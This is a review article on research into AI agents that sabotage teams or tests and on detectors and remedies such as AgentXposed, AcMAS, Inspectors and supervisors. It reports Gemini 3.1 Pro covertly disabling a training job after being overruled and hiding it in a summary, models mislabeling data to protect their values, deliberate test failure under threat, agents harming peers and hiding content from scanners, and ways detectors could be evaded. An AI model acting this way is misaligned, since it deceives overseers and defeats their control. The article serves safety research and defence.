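In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to choose the best-performing version. In one, the agent with the Rust version looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and the other two accepted the result and gave up their own assignments. This resembles suboptimal fixation more than a lockout does, because the agent prevailed through a one-sided proposal that its peers found reasonable.

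Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to those models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. It also concludes that more capable or individually better-behaved models do not automatically coordinate better.

A fight over orders is different from covert sabotage. Each agent harmed the others to finish its own assignment, so the motive would disappear if all three had received the same order. A covert saboteur works against the assignment it appears to share. The damage was also obvious, because an agent whose account stops working can tell that something is wrong even if a disguise hides who did it. The experiment shows that recent models will harm other agents that get in their way, but it doesn't measure how often one would quietly hand in a worse answer.

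### Covert sabotage without an order

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer. In a simulated AI company, an agent ran training experiments, the next of which would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. According to the project's records, the agent had objected, but the project lead had overruled it. Nobody told the agent to interfere.

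In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team. Instead, it found the file that specified what to remove and replaced it with one full of zeros, so the job ran for three hours, reported success and removed nothing. Gemini then posted a routine summary and admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the summary had left anything out.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the job covertly in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. Open interference was much more common. Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the job without permission in 13 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 11, but they told the team.

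These rates apply only to this scenario, which Lynch and colleagues refined by trial and error, mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, while looking for failures. Another model might have committed sabotage in a different version. Even in this version, a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to about 16 percent. The scenario also gave the model a moral objection to the work, which an agent answering exam questions would rarely have.

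A second experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows that a task with one correct answer can also give models such a motive. Models labeled each of 18 transcripts as compliant or non-compliant. In every transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant." The researchers varied only the prompt's description of how the company would use the labels.

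| Stated use of the labels | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Train future models not to behave like the "non-compliant" transcripts | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Train future models not to behave like the "compliant" transcripts | 16.7% | 3.3% |

*Share of 90 calls in which the model gave the wrong label.*

Some labels were wrong because a loose definition let models argue that an ethical refusal complied with a higher rule. But the definition was the same in both rows, so the stated use of the labels must explain the difference. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in only 6.7 percent of calls and no valid label in 75.6 percent, mostly because it declined to give one. When the researchers kept the loose definition but let models formally decline, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7 percent of calls.

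The models rank very differently in the two experiments. Four Claude models that never covertly sabotaged the training job gave wrong labels in 62 to 83 percent of calls when the correct label would train refusals away. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main covert saboteur in the training job, gave wrong labels in 1.1 percent. The transcripts made this result more likely, since they all showed a Claude model refusing on issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. Still, a model's behavior in one situation seems to be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

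A broader set of tests found no sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated research jobs at an AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. Some tasks were meant to provoke unusual behavior, such as research on making models less inclined to preserve themselves. An automated grader flagged some runs for sabotage, but every flagged run that the researchers checked was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, but a team can at least see from a refusal that the work has not been done.

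Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught. When reasoning before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 percent of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent. In the training-job scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspecting a test affected its behavior.

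A newer model's awareness of being tested seems to affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Anthropic doesn't report whether this made the model behave better or worse, so it is hard to know how much to adjust such audits' results.

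### Failing a test on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, shows which answers a model can easily spoil by itself.

In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) had three models read a document about a test before taking it. The document warned that the model would lose some of its abilities if it scored low, in the control condition, or high, in the other conditions. A plain version of the high-score threat changed accuracy by less than five points on every benchmark. Chaudhary then had another model rewrite that threat up to ten times and used the version that lowered scores most.

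| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.8 → 26.5 | 97.8 → 4.0 | 98.2 → 8.3 |
| GSM8K | 94.7 → 17.5 | 93.2 → 39.8 | 96.0 → 23.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 80.3 → 57.3 | 81.8 → 68.2 | 73.5 → 33.3 |
| HumanEval | 87.2 → 86.6 | 82.9 → 54.9 | 86.6 → 0.0 |

*Accuracy in percent, in the control condition and under the rewritten threat.*

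Arithmetic and GSM8K scores fell sharply in all three models. Both benchmarks were multiple-choice in this study, so a model that had found the right answer only had to pick another. GPT-4o-mini, for example, correctly added 26 and 760 to get 786, then chose 767. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because MMLU was also multiple-choice and its scores fell less.

On HumanEval, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost less than a point, while Llama failed every problem. GPT-4o-mini often seemed to intend to fail but solved the problem anyway. An automated check found signs of this intention in its reasoning on all 136 problems it had solved in the control condition, yet the model submitted working code for 86 of them. For one problem, it planned to cut the last character off the result, then wrote the program without that error. On arithmetic, it gave the right answer despite such signs only about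 4 percent of the time.

The check probably overstates how often GPT-4o-mini meant to fail, because it also counted reasoning that merely showed awareness of being tested. Chaudhary didn't report the same analysis for Claude, so it is unclear whether Claude tried to write faulty programs or ignored the threat.

None of this underperformance was spontaneous. Chaudhary argues that the models were protecting themselves rather than following an instruction, partly because the plain threat also set an accuracy limit and had almost no effect. But the rewritten threats were designed to lower scores, and at least one included an explicit order not to exceed a certain accuracy, which is hard to distinguish from an instruction to fail.

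In Xie and colleagues' agent teams, which also ran on GPT-4o-mini, performance fell more on programming than on arithmetic. Under Chaudhary's threat, however, the single model lost 94 points on arithmetic and 28 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

Other agents on the team may explain the contrast. They can redo a saboteur's wrong sum, but if the saboteur misleads them, they may also write a faulty program unintentionally, whereas a model working alone has to write the fault itself.

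However, code is not inherently hard for a lone model to spoil. Llama failed every HumanEval problem, and Huang and colleagues' lone GPT-3.5 agent wrote almost no working programs when its role was to introduce errors. GPT-4o-mini's working programs may therefore reflect how it responds to a threat more than how hard code is to spoil.

### Failing believably

To pass for a weaker model, a model has to miss a plausible number of questions. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a test psychologists use to identify people who exaggerate their difficulties. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a set of multiple-choice questions will do about as well as someone guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the person recognized the right answers and avoided them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gets an average of 25 right, and 15 or fewer only about once in a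 hundred attempts.

Recent models make this mistake. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models to perform at a given percentage of their normal ability on four-option questions.

| Requested share of normal ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
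| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |

*Accuracy achieved.*

Claude and Gemini both eventually fell to a score of 1.2 percent, Claude when asked to perform at 20 percent of its ability and Gemini at 30 percent. It is almost impossible to score that low without knowing the answers. But when Gan and colleagues asked a leading model to answer as a beginner would, it scored 32 percent and made varied errors, which is much more believable.

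The form of the answer also affects how believable the errors are. Gan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a weaker one and could adjust how strongly it did so. On multiple-choice questions, they could bring its score to within about two points of a target, but at the strongest setting 97 percent of its new errors were the same letter, D. When the model wrote structured requests to software tools, its errors closely resembled those of the weaker model. These results suggest that deliberate failure is harder to recognize in answers a model writes than in answers it picks from a list, although the result for tool requests comes from a single family of models.

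A saboteur in a team has an easier job than a model faking a low score, because it can answer most questions honestly and give wrong answers only to the ones that matter. If it sabotages one answer in ten, its overall score will look normal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging. But in tests, the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tried at completing covert side tasks without detection and at controlling what its written reasoning contained. Anthropic treats these test results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. They also make the monitoring finding slightly less reassuring, because monitoring is more likely to miss sandbagging by a model that is good at hiding it.

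### Hiding eggs in a video game

*Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky) describes an informal test of concealment in open-ended work. It took place in AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies share a group chat. Twelve agents built a role-playing video game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die every morning, and any that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day. A saboteur had to add a reference to an egg to the video game without the others noticing. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote out anyone they suspected.

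Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 got an egg in undetected, each on its second attempt. The other agents had built scanners that searched new code for egg-related words, but Opus 4.6 used a picture. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave itself away by announcing its plan in the group chat. Opus 4.5 added omelettes and tried to defend them, but Gemini 3.1 objected. The agents also caught GPT-5.1, which had planned to write the team's scanning procedure so that it could later get an egg past the scan, but then abandoned the plan.

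Even in a game, the models did not always follow the instruction to sabotage. Sonnet 4.6 refused at first, calling its decision ethical, and Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. When they drew the saboteur role again, both followed the instruction without hesitation, so a single refusal is weak evidence about what a model will do next time.

The game is much too small to rank models by their skill at deception. Chance determined which agents became saboteurs and how often, and Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never had the role. The saboteurs were also hiding a harmless object from colleagues who knew to look for one, whereas the honest agents in most team experiments had no warning.

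The warning led to a false accusation. GPT-5 had been quiet on the first day because of technical problems, and DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. As proof, DeepSeek-V3.2 cited the letters "EGG," which it claimed to see in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. The other agents all agreed and voted GPT-5 out, and GPT-5 apologized.

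## Detecting a saboteur and limiting the harm

The vote against GPT-5 in AI Village removed an honest agent. Any method of finding saboteurs can lead a team to make the same mistake or to keep a saboteur. Other remedies are meant to repair the work without accusing any agent.

### Personality scores as a detector

Xie and colleagues built a detector called AgentXposed and tried it on the saboteurs from their own experiments. It uses only what a customer could see, mainly each agent's messages and public role, and has three stages:

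1. **Baseline.** A language model acting as judge reads an agent's role and early messages and scores its personality out of 10 on six traits. The traits come from HEXACO, a model that psychologists use to describe people: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.
2. **Monitoring.** The judge updates the scores as the conversation continues. If they move by more than one point on average, AgentXposed flags the agent.
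3. **Follow-up.** The system questions the agent, basing each question on earlier replies, and the judge scores it again. The verdict depends on how far the scores have moved.

Suppose the judge lowers an agent's honesty-humility from 7 to 3, lowers agreeableness and conscientiousness by two points each, and leaves the other three traits unchanged. The average change is (4 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 1.33, so the agent is over the limit.

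In the MMLU conversation about the Battle of Badr, the saboteur started with a neutral profile. After it argued for the Battle of Uhud, the judge lowered its scores on those same three traits. The system then asked the saboteur why it disagreed with the historical consensus. It replied in a conciliatory tone but avoided the evidence against its answer. Xie and colleagues count this as further confirmation, but an honest agent that was mistaken about the history might have replied the same way.

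### What the detector caught

*Precision* is the share of flagged agents that really are saboteurs. *Recall* is the share of saboteurs that the detector flags. *F1* combines the two and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For suboptimal fixation in layered teams, the reported percentages are consistent with a test in which AgentXposed caught 62 of 80 saboteurs and wrongly flagged 12 honest agents. Those counts give a precision of 83.8 percent (62/74), a recall of 77.5 percent (62/80) and an F1 of 80.5.

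| Method | Decentralized | Centralized | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 77.6 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| Fake injection | 72.5 | 71.1 | 73.0 |
| Reframing | 71.6 | 72.9 | 74.2 |
| Execution delay | 64.8 | 66.7 | 70.3 |

*F1 of AgentXposed, out of 100.*

Xie and colleagues also tried two undisguised attacks. In one, an agent confidently stated made-up facts. In the other, the agent's instructions gave it a manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic personality. In centralized teams, AgentXposed scored above 89 on both attacks, at least 11 points higher than on fixation and 22 higher than on delay.

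By the same calculation, the detector raised between 12 and 16 false alarms in every combination of method and structure, so the number hardly depended on the method of sabotage. Delay has the lowest F1 because the detector missed more of the saboteurs that used it. Across the three structures, it caught 60 percent of those using delay and 75 percent of those using fixation, a gap too large to attribute to chance. It is much less certain that detection works better in layered teams. Over all four methods, the detector caught 70 percent of saboteurs in layered teams and 66 percent in decentralized ones, a difference of about one standard error.

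All these conversations came from MMLU, so the scores are not direct evidence about open-ended tasks. Xie and colleagues see a trade-off in which more damaging sabotage is easier to detect. That holds on MMLU, where fixation does the most damage. On HumanEval, however, reframing did far more damage than fixation, and they did not test detection there. Fixation may also be unusually easy to catch on multiple-choice questions, because the saboteur has to defend a wrong answer that the judge may recognize as wrong. When a team writes a scientist's biography, the saboteur could argue for leaving out the scientist's best work to save space, and the judge would have no error to notice.

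The researchers applied the detector to conversation logs, so they have not shown that it can stop a saboteur before it does damage.

The personality model's contribution is also doubtful. The judge's instructions tell it to look for overcomplication, irrelevant factors and attempts to steer the team toward worse solutions, which nearly describes the attacks. They also tell it to lower honesty-humility when it finds deception, so that score is partly a deception rating. Xie and colleagues report that HEXACO did better than the Big Five, another set of personality traits, by 10 to 15 points in layered teams. But the instructions for the Big Five version mention none of those warning signs, so the advantage may come from the instructions. A fairer comparison would include a judge asked only whether an agent is sabotaging the team.

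### When saboteurs are rare

A precision of 84 percent may not be good enough to act on, because it depends on how common saboteurs were in the test. Xie and colleagues do not give the number of honest agents. If each of the 80 layered teams had three members, one of them a saboteur, there would be 160 honest agents, and 12 false alarms would mean that the detector flags 7.5 percent of honest agents.

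The table applies that rate, and the recall of 77.5 percent, to 10,000 teams of three.

| Teams with a saboteur | Saboteurs caught | Honest agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,750 | 1,500 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 775 | 2,175 | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 78 | 2,243 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 2,249 | 0.3% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Precision falls because, as saboteurs become rarer, the detector catches fewer of them but still wrongly flags about as many honest agents. If one team in 100 has a saboteur, an operator who removes every flagged agent will remove about 29 honest agents for each saboteur.

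The result depends on the assumed number of honest agents, though not enough to make the detector reliable. If the test had included 1,000 of them, the false-alarm rate would be 1.2 percent, and with one saboteur per 100 teams, 18 percent of the detector's accusations would be right. For half to be right, it could flag only about one honest agent in 390.

Repeated flags would be stronger evidence than a single one. At the 7.5 percent rate, if one team in 100 has a saboteur, an agent flagged in two separate conversations has a 26 percent chance of being a saboteur, and one flagged in three has a 79 percent chance. These figures assume that the detector's mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because an honest agent whose job is to look for problems may seem disagreeable in every conversation.

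A flag is also more likely to be correct when there was already a reason for suspicion, such as an unexplained fall in the team's results after a new agent joined. But honest teams fail often enough that poor results alone are a weak reason to suspect sabotage.

### Borrowing from police interrogation

AgentXposed takes its follow-up questions from the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation. The questioner points out inconsistencies, presents signs of possible deception, and plays down the seriousness of the deception to make it easier to admit. It also asks about any pattern of disagreeing with the consensus, which puts an honest agent at risk when it alone has the right answer.

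The technique's reliability with people is disputed. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 experiments in which researchers accused volunteers of wrongdoing and knew who was guilty. The odds of a false confession were 3.0 times as high with accusatorial questioning as with direct questions, and 4.4 times as high as with questioning designed to gather information. If 10 percent of innocent people confessed when asked directly, odds 3.0 times as high would mean that about 25 percent confessed under accusatorial questioning.

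Playing down the offense also led to more false confessions than questioning aimed at gathering information, but Catlin and colleagues advise caution about that part of the analysis. Most of the volunteers were American college students. The experiments tested accusatorial questioning in general, and the Reid technique is the best-known example of it.

John E. Reid and Associates reply in *Correcting Misinformation About the Reid Technique* (2025) that their method always begins with a neutral interview in which the investigator accuses nobody. In *The Fallacy of Defense Attorney Claims* (2025), the company blames nearly all false confessions on investigators who behave coercively or inappropriately. The company dismisses another academic study in *Misinformation About the Reid Technique* (2026).

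The company's procedure for spotting liars, the Behavior Analysis Interview, also has critics. *From criminal interrogations to investigative interviews* (2023) surveyed 3,259 articles and found seven on the procedure. These include experiments that contradicted its predictions and one that found its standard questions useless for detecting lies.

These findings may not carry over to language models, which don't face prison, but models do give way under pressure. GPT-5 apologized after its colleagues wrongly voted it out, and the models that Hussain and Nielbo tested abandoned correct answers when their peers disagreed. AgentXposed doesn't need a confession to reach a verdict, but it treats a change in behavior as suspicious. Questioning could therefore make an honest agent look guiltier if it became defensive or changed its story.

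Xie and colleagues compare different personality models but not versions with and without the follow-up questioning, so it is unclear whether the questioning improves the results.

*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) recommends that police have evidence against a suspect before interrogating, and that they stop playing down an offense in ways that imply leniency. An agent team could similarly question an agent only when a source or a test contradicts something it wrote, and then ask neutral questions, such as where a figure came from.

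### Looking inside the model

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents another kind of detector, AcMAS, which reads an agent's activations instead of the wording of its messages. Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally as it produces text.

The operator first records honest agents at work. AcMAS takes the activations from the model's last layer at the end of each response, scales each set of numbers to the same length and averages them. The average, μ, represents normal behavior. For a new response with activations h, AcMAS calculates

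δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The result is small if the new activations point in roughly the same direction as the average, and it grows as they turn away. AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12. With a limit of 0.08, it flagged 12 percent of honest agents, and with 0.16 it missed 15 percent of compromised ones.

Xu, Tan and colleagues tested the defense against text planted in an agent's input, falsified tool results and false entries in an agent's memory. The two main competing defenses, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, search for suspicious patterns in the network of messages between agents. G-Safeguard is trained on labeled examples of attacks, which BlindGuard does not require.

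| Detector | Agents work in rounds | Agents work at their own pace |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 |

*Range of F1 over five sets of tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.*

AcMAS clearly beats both, especially when the agents don't take turns. But the figures aren't comparable with the 0.65 to 0.81 that AgentXposed scored on the same scale, because the tasks, attacks and share of compromised agents all differed.

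AcMAS would also raise mostly false alarms if saboteurs were rare. At its best, it flagged 95 percent of compromised agents and 4 percent of honest ones. If one in every 100 three-agent teams had a single saboteur, only about 7 percent of the agents it flagged would be saboteurs.

Many of the agents it caught had also been misled and were not saboteurs in the usual sense. In one example, the question is whether hertz measure pitch, and the planted passages plausibly suggest that pitch depends on more than frequency. An agent that reads them and answers "no" has nothing to hide. The attacks therefore resemble fake injection from the victim's side. The experiments did not include an agent with secret orders to argue for a worse answer, shift the question or waste time, and such an agent might have different activations.

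The main practical limit of AcMAS is that it needs access to the model's internal numbers, so Xu, Tan and colleagues used models that anyone can download, such as GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V3. A customer who pays to use Claude or GPT over the internet could not run it, but the companies that operate those models could. It would add little delay, since detection increased response time by only about 0.2 percent.

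AcMAS doesn't need an answer key, so in principle it could monitor a team writing a biography. But its baseline for normal activations depends on the task the honest agents were doing when the operator recorded them. It performed worse at first when the team moved to a new kind of task, and recovered after the researchers added honest examples from that task. Re-estimating the baseline average takes 50 to 100 such examples. Someone has to make sure they are honest, which is harder for prose than for arithmetic. Xu, Tan and colleagues leave open what would happen if an attacker shifted the activations gradually.

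### Repairing the work without an accusation

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies that don't require identifying the agent at fault. The Challenger adds text to every agent's role description that allows the agent to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message between the others and corrects any errors before passing it on.

The table gives the results for Self-collaboration, the programming team with an analyzer, a coder and a tester.

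| Team | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with a rewritten role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder's messages altered | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

*HumanEval accuracy in percent.*

The team lost 32.9 points when the coder's role told it to introduce errors, and the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of them, hence the paper's claim to recover "up to 96.4%" of the lost performance. When messages were altered instead, the two remedies recovered 93 percent of the loss. Either remedy alone recovered most of the loss, and using both did not lower the honest team's accuracy.

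The remedies probably worked so well because the other agents were already able to fix the code. Huang and colleagues point out that all the agents run on the same model, so a tester can usually program as well as a coder. Before the change, the tester apparently did not treat correcting the coder as its job.

Huang and colleagues tested the remedies only on programming and in two of their six systems. An earlier result suggests that the remedies would help less elsewhere. On realistic tasks, the correcting agent of Li, Mi and colleagues, which works much like an Inspector, recovered only part of the performance lost to false claims.

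Both remedies also create openings for a saboteur. An Inspector can rewrite every message in the team, the same power the researchers gave their message-altering attack, so a compromised Inspector could do more harm than a compromised coder. The Challenger lets every agent object, which a saboteur could use to delay the work. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy under these remedies but not token use.

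### Dropping the weakest member

In their *Among Us* experiments, Yang, Ding and colleagues screen the models before the discussion. Each model first answers by itself, then an outside supervisor scores the answers and the system excludes the models with the lowest scores. This does not require determining whether a bad answer was deliberate. One supervisor was a small Qwen model acting as judge, and the other was a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

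On average, the systems returned to about 95 percent of their initial performance, which is a much weaker result than recovering 95 percent of the loss. In the debate system, HumanEval accuracy was 87.1 percent without a malicious model and 77.9 percent with one whose internal activity the researchers had altered. The judge raised it to 83.6 percent, which is 96 percent of the initial score but recovers only 62 percent of the loss. With no intervention, the team would still have had 89 percent of its initial score.

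In other cases, the remedy raised accuracy above its level before the sabotage. In the feedback system, HumanEval accuracy was 64.3 percent with an honest team, fell to 56.4 percent with a saboteur, and rose to 87.9 percent with a supervisor added. Removing a saboteur can't explain a score nearly 24 points above the honest team's. The supervisor probably helped by excluding weak answers of any kind. It might have raised the honest team's score too, but the results include no honest team with a supervisor.

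Yang, Ding and colleagues also tested an alternative to the outside supervisor, in which the models vote on which of them to exclude. In the two systems where models read one another's text, voting came within about one point of the outside supervisor on average. The supervisor had a clearer advantage in systems that send each question to a single model. Recovery was weakest on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines improper requests. Systems returned to 89 percent of their initial performance on that test on average, and to about 75 percent in the worst case.

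A covert saboteur could get around this check by giving a good first answer and then misleading the others during the discussion. The malicious models in these tests were not set up to do this, because the researchers had altered or trained them to give bad answers from the start.

### Removing or redirecting a suspect

Xie and colleagues tested two responses to an agent that a detector has flagged. *Kick* removes the agent from the team. *Guide* keeps it and, over several turns, sends it messages written as if from the customer to remind it of its role and the task.

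They tried removal and redirection only against suboptimal fixation. Removing the saboteur raised accuracy by about 10 points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic, close to the drop fixation had caused. On HumanEval, however, removing it lowered accuracy in all three team structures. Redirection raised HumanEval accuracy by 2 to 4 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

Xie and colleagues suggest that programming benefits from having more agents. They may be right, but fixation had also lowered HumanEval scores by only 4 to 10 points, so there was less to gain from removing the saboteur. Removal might have been worthwhile against reframing, which lowered decentralized teams' scores there by 33 points. In a layered team, the effect also depends on which agent is removed, since without the validator no agent is left to correct the final program.

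Xu, Tan and colleagues found a similar drawback to isolating suspected agents in a team of five specialists that answered questions by combining several documents. The share of tasks the team finished fell from 96 percent to 68 percent with G-Safeguard and 66 percent with BlindGuard. AcMAS instead pushes a suspect's activations back toward the average for honest agents and has the suspect write its response again. With AcMAS, the team finished 96 percent of its tasks, and the attack succeeded in 5 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent without a defense. A finished task was not necessarily correct, but the researchers report that accuracy also recovered.

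The choice between these responses depends on how often the accusation is wrong. If 29 of every 30 suspects are honest, removing them all would badly disrupt many teams in order to stop a few saboteurs. Redirecting an honest agent only adds some messages. But redirection may also do little to stop a real saboteur, which can agree with the reminder and carry on. If the saboteur is trying to delay the team, the extra messages would add to the delay.

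### With and without an answer key

A team that can check its answer has little need to identify the saboteur. An Inspector that runs a program against the user's tests will catch a fault whether the coder was malicious or confused. A second agent can likewise catch an error in a word problem by solving it from scratch before reading the first agent's solution. For tasks like these, it is better to repair the answer first and remove an agent only after it has repeatedly caused trouble.

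A biography has no such test. An Inspector could look up each claim, but this is slow and would not reveal important omissions. A supervisor could use a reward model to compare whole drafts, but reward models are trained to match human preferences, and people may like a fluent account that contains a wrong date. A fixed budget limits delay without anyone having to judge which agent is wasting time.

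Despite their low precision, AgentXposed and AcMAS could help operators decide what to check. In the example with one saboteur per 100 teams, AgentXposed would flag fewer than 8 percent of all agents, including more than three quarters of the saboteurs. An editor could look up every claim the flagged agents made and spot-check the rest, without removing any agents. Xie and colleagues did not test AgentXposed on biographies, so this assumes that it does as well on them as it did on multiple-choice questions.
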